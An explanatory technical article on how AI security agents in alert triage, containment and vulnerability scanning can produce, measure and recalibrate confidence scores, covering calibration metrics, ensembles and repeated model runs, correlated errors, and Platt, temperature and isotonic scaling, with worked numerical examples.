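# Confidence calibration and abstention in AI security agents

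## What a security agent decides and what its confidence should mean

A security agent is an AI system that uses tools to investigate and act on security matters. It may search logs, cut a machine off from the network, report a software flaw or submit a patch. A large language model (LLM) typically chooses what the agent looks up next and when it stops. Many agents attach a confidence score to their decisions, which is a number or level meant to show how likely a decision is to be right. Calibration is how closely those scores match how often the decisions are right. Abstention means declining to decide, usually because the score is too low.

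Much of this work takes place in security operations centres, where analysts watch the alerts that detection software raises. In the first stage, alert triage, someone closes each alert as harmless or passes it on for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, very few of which are real compromises. Google sells an agent for this stage. According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it searches logs, looks up addresses and files in threat intelligence, and reconstructs which program started which. After about 60 seconds on average, it returns a verdict of true or false positive with a confidence level.

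Suppose that at 3 a.m. someone logs in to an accountant's account from a country where the firm has no staff, and the alert names the accountant's laptop. The agent can isolate the laptop, close the alert or decline to decide. Closing the alert is a decision that nothing is wrong, whereas declining leaves the case to a person or to further investigation.

Each choice can be a mistake. If the agent closes the alert and the login was an attack, the alert may get no further review and the intruder carries on. This error is common. Tsegai and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts to five standard agent designs, all running GPT-4.1 (a model from April 2025), and every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Their redesign, on the same model, dismissed 3.1% of them and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

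If the agent isolates the laptop and the accountant was just travelling, the accountant loses most network access until someone releases the machine. Microsoft's Defender product isolates devices automatically. Microsoft limits how long the isolation lasts and lets operators undo it, but acknowledges that such actions can affect business operations.

When an agent declines to decide, an analyst has to spend time on the case, and a real attack can progress in the meantime. In a customer case that Microsoft published, Defender isolated a compromised machine 128 seconds after the first detection, before the attacker's second program could establish itself. Microsoft picked the case to promote the feature, so it is evidence of how fast an attack can move, but not of how often waiting does harm.

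Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, treat a missed attack as far worse than a needless investigation. They argue that even a statistically sound probability can mislead an analyst who cannot connect it to the effects of escalating or closing an alert. Errors in containment are harder to weigh, since a false alarm there stops somebody's work. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes security chiefs who want to know, before they authorise an autonomous agent, what the consequences of false positives will be, whether its actions can be reversed and when a person must step in.

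### Three things called confidence

Suppose the agent reports 0.95 for the accountant's login. That could be a statement about the diagnosis: a 95% chance that somebody other than the accountant logged in. Microsoft's identity service has a quantity of this kind, the sign-in risk, which Microsoft defines as the probability that a login request does not come from the account's owner. (A risk of 0.05 is the same thing as 0.95 confidence that the login is harmless, so it matters which way round a product reports it.)

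The agent's confidence could also refer to the action, which can easily be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. An attacker who stole only the password may be reading the accountant's mail from another computer. Isolating the laptop would then cut off the accountant but not the attacker, while disabling the account would have worked. If the chance of a stolen password is 0.95, and in 60% of such thefts the attacker also has a foothold on the laptop, then isolation is the right action with probability 0.57.

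The example workflow in Google's *Agentic Automation* treats diagnosing an alert and choosing a response as one decision. A true-positive verdict leads straight to a step such as isolating the host or blocking the user, at any confidence level. Only the false-positive branch depends on confidence. It closes the alert if confidence is high and sends it to an analyst if confidence is low or medium. Customers can set up the branches differently.

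The last possibility is that 0.95 refers to the whole task, which includes finding out how the attacker got in, containing every affected account and removing anything the attacker left behind. If a task has ten independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.95, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Real steps are not independent, though, so multiplying their scores can give a miscalibrated score for the task even when each step's score is calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 is calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never succeeds if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

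Two actions with the same chance of failure can call for different responses. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with emailing the wrong person.

### Calibration

So a claim about calibration has to name its event. Let the event be "this isolation was the right action". The agent is calibrated if, for every score p that it reports,

P(correct | score = p) = p.

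Of the isolations scored 0.95, 95% should be right; of those scored 0.6, 60%.

Suppose an agent isolates 100 machines, each with a score of 0.95, and analysts later find that 74 of the isolations were right. The score implied about five mistakes, but there were 26. If the true rate were 95%, the number of correct isolations would typically fall within two or three of 95, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The sample gives a less precise idea of what the score should have been, because with 100 cases the true rate could lie anywhere from about 65% to 82%.

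This matters because people act on the agent's stated confidence. A firm that tolerates one wrong isolation in ten would let this agent work unattended, and one in four of its isolations would be wrong. Calibration rules out this mismatch between stated and actual error rates. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that someone who sees only a calibrated score can do no better than treat it as the true probability, whatever the consequences of a right or wrong decision. They also prove the converse, that a score is calibrated if treating it as the true probability is optimal for every possible decision.

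But calibration holds only on average over all cases. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but wrong for a small group with a certain medical history. Similarly, a security agent could be calibrated over a firm's laptops but poorly calibrated on its few servers. Calibration also does not determine a single correct probability for each case. Two calibrated forecasters can put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and 30%, because they group tomorrow with different sets of days.

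### Why calibration is not enough

Replacing every 0.95 with 0.74 calibrates the overconfident agent's scores on those hundred cases, but it doesn't separate the 26 wrong isolations from the 74 right ones. Because all the cases have the same score, any threshold lets all of them through or none. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that, in general, recalibration can remove the mismatch between score and frequency but cannot by itself supply information about the cases that was missing from the original score.

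An agent can be calibrated without being useful. Of the 1,247 alerts in the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built, 1,022 were harmless. An agent that closed every alert and reported 0.82 confidence each time would be calibrated on that sample, but it would send no alerts to analysts and miss all 225 attack alerts.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested the trick on an image classifier. They measured its average accuracy on 10,000 labelled images, then reported that average as the confidence for each of 40,000 other images. Expected calibration error, the standard measure (defined below), fell from 9.42 points for the unmodified model to 0.18. Temperature scaling, a respected correction method, reduced it to 2.59. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because the predictions had not changed. Anyone who compared the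 methods only on accuracy and calibration error would have chosen the constant confidence.

Microsoft's figure for automatic containment is also an average. Microsoft uses "confidence" to mean detector precision, the share of detections that are real attacks, and says it keeps this at 99% or higher for containment actions. The figure helps a firm decide whether to turn the feature on, but it doesn't help an analyst identify which containments were mistakes, and it doesn't cover attacks that triggered no action.

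The constant score lacks ranking ability, which is the tendency to score right decisions higher than wrong ones, whatever the numerical values. An agent needs ranking ability to decline the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

### Measuring both

Four measures recur in the research, and their results conflict in important ways. The table applies them to four invented agents. Each agent isolates 100 machines and is right 74 times; only their confidence scores differ.

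| Agent | Scores | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Error among the 60 highest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, overconfident | 0.95 on all | 0.21 | 0.237 | 0.50 | 26% (60 picked at random) |
| Flat, calibrated | 0.74 on all | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 | 26% (60 picked at random) |
| Sorting, calibrated | 0.95 on 60 (57 right), 0.425 on 40 (17 right) | 0 | 0.126 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Sorting, overconfident | 0.99 on the same 60, 0.90 on the same 40 | 0.21 | 0.217 | 0.83 | 5% |

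**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between score and accuracy. Since few cases share exactly the same score, researchers sort the cases into bins, say ten equal intervals from 0 to 1, and compute

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean score in bin|.

The flat, overconfident agent's scores all fall in one bin, where the gap is 0.95 − 0.74 = 0.21. ECE doesn't measure ranking, which is why the table has two zeros. It also depends on the bins, sometimes to an absurd degree. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two cases, one with outcome 0 and one with outcome 1. The predictor scores the first just below one half and the second just above. With an odd number of bins, both scores fall in the middle bin, the errors cancel and ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary separates the scores and ECE is almost 0.5.

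**The Brier score** avoids bins. It is the mean of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It splits into a part for miscalibration and a part that shrinks as the confidence score separates easy cases from hard ones. Inflated confidence scores account for 0.044 of the first agent's 0.237, and the remaining 0.192 is what the agent would get if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, this measure revealed that the constant was worse than temperature scaling, with Brier scores of 27.51 and 21.95 respectively (both multiplied by 100).

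The drawback of the Brier score is that it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. The fourth agent scores worse than the flat, calibrated one (0.217 against 0.192), even though its confidence is a much better guide to which isolations to hold back. The Brier score can also look misleadingly good when events are rare. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, a system that gives every alert an attack probability of 0.001 gets a Brier score of about 0.001 without detecting any attacks.

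**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the sorting agents there are 74 × 26 = 1,924 such pairs. The right decision scores higher in 1,311 of them and ties in 562, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Papers on intrusion detection often report an AUROC for separating attacks from harmless events, which doesn't measure how well the score separates the agent's right decisions from its wrong ones.

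AUROC ignores the values of the scores. The third and fourth agents have the same AUROC, but a rule of "isolate at 0.9 or above" would hold back 40 of the third agent's cases and none of the fourth's. AUROC also ignores how often the agent is right, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Improving calibration does not necessarily improve AUROC. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method with the best overall calibration lowered AUROC in most cases, probably because it reduced a continuous score to about ten values.

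**The risk-coverage curve** is the measure closest to the decision an operator faces. Coverage is the share of cases on which the agent acts, and selective error is the error rate on those cases. The curve plots selective error against coverage as the confidence threshold is lowered. The sorting agents have 5% selective error at 60% coverage and 26% at full coverage. The curve depends on both the agent's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that an ensemble (several models whose outputs are combined) can therefore have a lower curve than a single model without being better at spotting its own failures.

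Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, but Traub and colleagues show that this area gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence. They prefer to measure wrong actions as a share of all cases, including the declined ones. For the sorting agents at 60% coverage, that share is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 60. When they calculated the area from this share, the ranking of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six data sets.

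In their usual form, all four measures give every mistake the same weight, whether the agent isolated a harmless laptop or a hospital's only scheduling server. The risk-coverage curve also doesn't penalize declining, but Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that declines halfway through a task may have to abandon partial work and may already have taken steps it cannot undo.

### Three views on when an agent should act

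Some would let the agent act whenever its calibrated confidence score clears a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The score can be calibrated with, for instance, Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled cases. Others would choose a rule for acting that keeps the rate of wrong actions under a stated limit, and accept however many declined cases that requires. A third group would check each finding with a test, such as reproducing a reported flaw, so that the decision does not depend on the agent's confidence. They would also restrict the agent to actions whose damage is small or reversible.

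## Getting a confidence score from an ensemble

An agent that acts only when its confidence is above a threshold needs a confidence score. The raw score doesn't have to be a probability, because recalibration can adjust its values later. But it must generally be higher for correct judgments than for wrong ones, because recalibration can't fix a poor ranking.

### Signals from one model

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the model is about to state its verdict on the accountant's login and gives "malicious" a probability of 0.9 and "harmless" 0.1. The 0.9 can serve as a confidence score. Strictly, though, it measures how likely the model is to write "malicious" next, and it may be close to 1 just because the reasoning the model has already written points to that verdict.

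An operator can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask it whether its own answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true". *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares these two signals with the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer. On 50 graduate-level science questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, that share had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31), followed by stated confidence (0.21) and the true-or-false check (0.19). With so few questions, this order could be due to chance, and the stated confidence was readable for only 39 of them. All three signals were badly calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.30 to 0.39.

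### Averaging separately trained networks

The standard recipe for getting confidence from several networks comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained M networks, typically five, on the same data. Each started from different random weights and met the data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their probabilities:

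p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x).

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. The Brier score improved along with accuracy, and most of the improvement came with the first five networks. In another test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, so every prediction was wrong. Larger ensembles were less confident in their predictions on the letters.

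Besides the mean, an ensemble gives a measure of how much its members disagree. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a login is an attack:

| Login | Five scores | Mean | Average uncertainty within a network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.85 |

The last two columns use entropy, H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0 when q is 0 or 1. Disagreement is the entropy of the mean score minus the average entropy of the individual scores.

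A threshold on the mean treats logins A and B alike, although their uncertainty has different causes. For login A, every network gives a probability near 50%. More training data of the same kind would not help, but another fact about the case might, such as whether the accountant is travelling. For login B, some networks give a probability near 0 and others near 1. This tends to happen when the training data contained few similar cases, so networks that fit the data equally well give different results on new ones.

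*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these measures respond to unfamiliar malware. Of 200,000 test files, 363 belonged to malware families absent from the training data. In two of the three kinds of model tested, uncertainty was mostly higher for those files than for familiar malware. The third, a logistic regression, mostly didn't show this increase, probably because such a simple model leaves little room for disagreement.

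### Malware detection at very low false positive rates

Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to catch as much malware as possible while almost never flagging a harmless file. Antivirus software scans so many harmless files that a false positive rate of even 1 in 1,000 can be too high. They averaged the scores of five networks that the security company Sophos had released, which differed only in their random starting points. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detection rate rose from an expected 0.69 for earlier methods to 0.80.

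On a test set with 1.36 million malicious files, that is about 150,000 more detections. The ensemble flagged about 12 of the 2.8 million harmless files. Yet overall accuracy rose only from 98.56% for a single network to 98.81%. This is probably because, at such a strict limit, a handful of harmless files with very high scores determine the threshold. If one network accidentally gives a harmless file a very high score, the other four bring the average down, so the threshold can be lower.

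Nguyen and colleagues also adjusted each file's score according to the ensemble's uncertainty, including disagreement among its members. This raised detection only from 0.802 to 0.805, so nearly all of the improvement came from averaging. The adjustment was more useful for a weaker detector built from decision trees. With a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the unadjusted ensemble of trees had an actual rate of 0.149%, while the adjusted versions had rates between 0.097% and 0.109%. Even so, the trees caught only about a tenth of the malware at the strictest limit.

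Nguyen and colleagues chose every threshold on separate validation files. Earlier studies had often chosen it on the test files, which nobody can do in practice and which could distort the detection rate by more than 30%. The figures at 1 in 100,000 are still rough, because the size of the test set times the target rate is about 42, and Nguyen and colleagues advise at least 100. Their detectors also classified single files without running them, a much narrower task than an agent's investigation.

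### Repeated runs of one language model

Training a large language model five times to get a confidence score would cost far too much. The usual substitute is to run one model several times and count votes, as some alert-triage agents do. The runs can reach different verdicts because the model picks its tokens partly at random, but they all use the same weights, so they can all make the same mistake. If the model calls a harmless login an attack almost every time, more runs will only give a more exact estimate of how often it does so.

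Ding tested this by collecting 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The full GPT-4.1, which also ran the triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions. In 48% of those high-agreement cases, the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its answers were less consistent, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. The models are older and the questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current security agents. They do show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and agreement among its answers is then weaker evidence that it is right.

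Repetition looks more informative in code scanning. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each scan five times and compared the findings with those of a conventional scanner. Of 158 distinct findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared only once and 22 appeared every time. How often a finding recurs therefore separates the two groups well, but Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference. Unmatched findings are also not necessarily false, since one exposed a likely gap in Snyk's product.

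Runs can also all miss the same flaws, no matter how many runs there are. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans by an agent that looks for code resembling past flaws. The scans shared a core of findings, and each added others that varied at random. Repeating the scan recovered flaws that the model had misjudged in some runs, but not flaws that the scanner's rules didn't cover.

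### How shared errors weaken a vote

Suppose n voters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two of their votes is r. The variance of the share of right votes is

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

When voters are independent, the correlation r between them is 0, and averaging n votes divides the variance by n. When voters are positively correlated, n of them reduce the variance only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters would. For example, ten voters with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it only as much as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent voters.

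| Correlation r | Worth of 10 voters | Worth of 100 voters | Limit, however many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026), in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, measured a related effect in repeated scans. They gave each of 50 language models ten attempts at detecting each of 50 publicly known software flaws, for a total of 25,000 attempts. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of detection from the language model's abilities and the flaw's characteristics. The number of successes in ten attempts varied more than it would if each attempt were an independent draw with the predicted chance, which statisticians call overdispersion. Some pairings of language model and flaw succeeded much more often than predicted and others much less, because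 whatever raised or lowered the chance of detection in a pairing affected all ten attempts.

The study estimates κ ≈ 6.8, where a smaller κ means more overdispersion. In the usual form of this statistical model, the correlation between two attempts is 1/(κ + 1), here about 0.13, so ten attempts are worth about 4.6 independent ones. If a language model is expected to detect a flaw 30% of the time, ten independent attempts would all miss it with probability 0.028. With this much overdispersion, the probability is 0.11, so ten clean scans are much weaker evidence of clean code than they would be if the attempts were independent.

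*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* proposes mixing models. The strongest model would find 26.7 of the 50 flaws on average in one pass. Running it enough times to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 would cost $41, whereas a mixture of cheap models reached the same target for less than $1. However, the researchers deliberately chose flaws that models detect on some runs and miss on others, and repeated attempts help most with such flaws. The target also doesn't account for false reports.

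The advantage of mixing models was smaller in *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by the same company, AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability scanners. *HoF-Bench* tested ten small models on 95 flaws that AISLE's systems had discovered. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, and one pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, about half the price of the best model's four passes. Repeated passes were again more alike than independent draws would be. This benchmark doesn't measure false reports either.

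### Votes across different models

Different models find different flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two scans with each of 24 configurations. Together, the scans found 265 confirmed security flaws, of which the best configuration found 160. Pooling findings this way increases the number of real flaws available to verify. Producing a confidence score is harder, because the score has to indicate which of the pooled findings are real.

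Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than the number of voters suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was about as accurate as the best single model on one data set, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others.

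In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote missed some of these answers because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Choosing only strong models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture.

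There is less evidence from security, but shared errors occur there too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports samples of harmless code that every model it tested flagged as vulnerable, including the specialised model that the paper promotes. An ensemble of these models would show no disagreement on those samples, even though its verdict would be wrong.

The share of cases on which every model fails limits how accurate any vote can be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains that this share can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models, because many patterns of joint failure fit the same correlations. In that study, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while at least one model in a larger group succeeded on each of 130 science questions. A firm has to measure the share for its own models on labelled cases.

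Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a study of models that translate software from one language to another, treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as strong evidence that someone should check the output. Its first silently wrong translation was found when a second model, tried only to save money, gave a different result. Checking for disagreement can take little compute. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the first one's answer in a single pass without generating any text. The resulting score predicted correctness better than the first model's own uncertainty on three general question sets. On the set that mainly tested knowledge, the second model had to be different from the first but didn't have to be stronger.

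Giving one model several roles is a poor substitute for using different models, at least as *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) tested it. Four agents examined Python code for security, correctness, performance and style, and those that needed a language model all used Claude Opus 4.5. The test set held 100 vulnerable samples and 102 fixed ones. When the system flagged code on a warning from either the security or the correctness agent, it caught 82.7% of the vulnerable samples but also flagged 85.0% of the fixed ones. A vote weighted by each agent's past accuracy and current confidence caught 37.7% of the vulnerable samples and flagged 35.3% of the fixed ones.

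Flagging code at random would also give two nearly equal percentages. So changing the voting rule made the system more or less cautious, but the system didn't separate vulnerable code from fixed code under either rule. Rajan defends the first rule by arguing that a false alarm only takes up review time, while a missed flaw can lead to a breach. The test is hard because the vulnerable and fixed versions may differ by a single line, and ordinary harmless code may be easier to recognize as safe. Still, the agents' combined verdict would be little help in deciding whether a patch had worked.

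### Learning when to decline

The simplest way to use an ensemble is to decline whenever its mean confidence is below a fixed threshold. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small additional network to decide when to decline. This network learns to predict the ensemble's errors on labelled cases kept out of the ensemble's training, using two numbers that the paper calls consensus and disagreement. The system declines when the predicted chance of error is above a cutoff, which an operator sets by stating a target accuracy and a target share of declined cases.

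All the tests used medical images, from twelve datasets of X-ray, CT and MRI scans. On average, DEGRE reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. But some of the datasets are tiny. The percentages for one set of head scans are consistent with a test on just 30 images, where a single error changes the result a lot.

It is also doubtful that disagreement produced the gain. The consensus input is the highest probability in the ensemble's averaged prediction, and the "disagreement" input is the entropy of that same average. Neither depends on how far apart the members' predictions are. Logins A and B above have the same average, so DEGRE would treat them the same way. When there are only two possible answers, the entropy can be calculated from the highest probability, so it adds no information. A version for security agents could use the spread between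 members instead, but the malware study's learned adjustment used that spread and gained little over plain averaging.

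## Turning scores into probabilities with Platt scaling

The average score of an ensemble can put an agent's decisions in a useful order and still be far too high or too low as a probability. Platt scaling corrects the number by comparing past scores with how often the decisions turned out to be right. Platt (1999) developed it for support vector machines, a type of classifier that outputs a number on no fixed scale. The sign of the number gives the predicted class, but its size isn't a probability. Platt left the classifier as it was and added a curve with two parameters:

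p = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)).

For a security agent, s is the raw score and p is the probability that the decision is right. A sets how steeply p changes with s, and is negative if decisions with higher scores are more likely to be right. B shifts the curve left or right.

Suppose a firm fits this curve to its agent's past isolations and gets A = −3 and B = 1.8.

| Averaged ensemble score s | As + B | Probability p |
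|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | −1.05 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.77 |

If the ensemble's score for isolating the accountant's laptop is 0.95, Platt scaling converts it to a 74% chance that isolation is right. A unanimous score of 1.0 becomes 77%, because this agent's unanimous isolations have been wrong almost a quarter of the time. The agent could therefore never isolate a machine unattended at a firm that requires a 90% probability.

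### Fitting the curve

The firm first needs labelled decisions that it did not use to build the agent. Platt explains in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* that training pushes many of a support vector machine's outputs to exactly 1 or −1 on the training examples, a pattern that new cases don't follow. One solution is to hold out 30% of the data for fitting the curve. Another is to split the data into three parts, train on two and score the third, and rotate until every example has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. Even if the firm rents a language model instead of training one, cases it used to tune the agent's prompts are unsuitable for the same reason.

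The next step is to choose A and B by maximum likelihood, which means finding the curve under which the observed outcomes are most probable. As Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, write it out, the fit minimizes

F(A, B) = −Σ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where tᵢ is the target for case i. The obvious targets are 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Platt instead uses (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong decisions.

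The choice between Platt's targets and targets of 1 and 0 matters when labels are scarce. Suppose the calibration set has ten right decisions, all scored 0.9, and two wrong ones, both scored 0.5. With targets of 1 and 0, the fitted curve would grow steeper without limit, and the probability for a score of 0.9 would approach 1. With Platt's targets, a score of 0.9 becomes 11/12, or about 0.92, and 0.5 becomes 0.25. With thousands of cases, the two kinds of target are almost the same.

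Lin, Lin and Weng proved that F is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a false minimum. They also found that Platt's published pseudocode computed F with the same target for every case and was prone to numerical overflow. Even after they corrected the target, the code averaged 589 overflow errors per fit on one of their two data sets. Their corrected version has long been part of LIBSVM, a software library for support vector machines.

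The last step is a check on fresh data. According to the manual for Gist, a program that implements Platt's method, the data for training the classifier, fitting the curve and making predictions must not overlap. With security data, it also makes sense to keep all alerts from one intrusion in the same part, since separating them puts nearly identical cases in different parts.

Platt assumed this shape for the curve because the outputs he saw for each class fell off roughly exponentially. If that holds, Bayes' rule makes the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a straight-line function of the score. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, push probabilities away from 0 and 1, leaving an S-shaped distortion that suits Platt's curve. They also found that naive Bayes, a simple method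 that treats every piece of evidence as independent, pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. An overconfident agent has the same problem. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple remedy is to replace s in the formula with the log odds of the score. The curve can then leave a calibrated score unchanged, which it can't do with the raw score.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, has only one parameter. It divides the network's raw outputs z by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the formula for class j as

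pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

A T above 1 makes the network less confident. For a yes-or-no decision, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling on the log odds without B. With T = 2.8, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.74, much as before, and 0.6 becomes 0.54. But scores of 0.5 and 1.0 stay the same whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't correct an agent that is right only 30% of the time when it reports 0.5.

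Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits the best non-decreasing step function to the calibration set, with the number of steps determined by the data. This flexibility makes it prone to overfitting small calibration sets. If the five highest-scored decisions in the set all happen to be right, the top step is 1.0, and the agent will report certainty based on five cases.

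| Method | Parameters | Data needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Least | Can't correct scores that are too high or too low at 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Little, but both right and wrong decisions | Misfits if the true relation has another shape |
| Isotonic regression | As many steps as the data support | Most | Gives extreme or tied probabilities where cases are few |

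The constant B is also the one that has to change if real attacks become more or less common but attacks and non-attacks each look the same as before.

### Combining first, calibrating second

An ensemble's Platt curve should be fitted to its members' combined output, because an average of calibrated probabilities is usually not calibrated. Suppose half of the logins under review are attacks, and two calibrated detectors judge each login, one by its location and the other by its device. Each detector gives every login an attack probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. The two detectors' mistakes are independent among attacks and among harmless logins.

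When both scores are 0.8, their average is 0.8. But an attack produces this pair of scores with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a harmless login with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance of an attack is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. The average is too low because it doesn't account for the agreement between two separate pieces of evidence.

Now suppose both detectors use the same evidence and always give the same score. The average is again 0.8, but this time 0.8 is correct. The correct probability for a given average therefore depends on how much the detectors' errors overlap. We can learn it from labelled cases with the combined score, but not by checking the detectors one at a time. In the example with independent errors, a Platt curve with A = −9.24 and B = 4.62 turns averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 into the correct 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06.

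Calibrating once at the end also means fitting two parameters in total instead of two per member. But the firm has to refit the curve whenever it replaces a member or changes the number of runs, since either can change how much the errors overlap.

### What an increasing curve can't change

As long as A is negative, p rises whenever s rises, so Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order and doesn't change AUROC or the risk-coverage curve. It does change which cases clear a fixed threshold.

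For the overconfident sorting agent in the earlier table, a Platt curve with A at about −36 maps a score of 0.99 to a probability of 0.95, and a score of 0.90 to 0.425. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent holds back the 40 lower-scored isolations, which prevents 23 mistakes. The other three mistakes have the same score as 57 correct decisions, so no curve can separate them.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how much accuracy an agent loses through poor ordering. A perfect ordering would put every right decision first. If the agent is right in a share a of all cases, its accuracy would then be 100% up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. They call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. At 60% coverage, the gap is 5 points for the sorting agents and 26 points for the flat agents. At 80% coverage, the ideal is 0.74/0.80 = 92.5% and the sorting agents reach about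 82%, a gap of nearly 11 points. Overconfident and calibrated versions of the same agent have the same gap at every coverage.

The paper then bounds the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap(c) ≤ ε_Bayes(c) + ε_approx(c) + ε_rank(c) + ε_stat + ε_misc(c).

The Bayes term covers cases that the evidence doesn't settle, such as a login that could equally be the accountant's or a thief's. The approximation term covers models too limited to use the evidence they have. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the average chance of being right among the best fraction c of cases, minus the same average among the cases the score selects. The last two terms cover small test samples and practical problems such as distribution shift.

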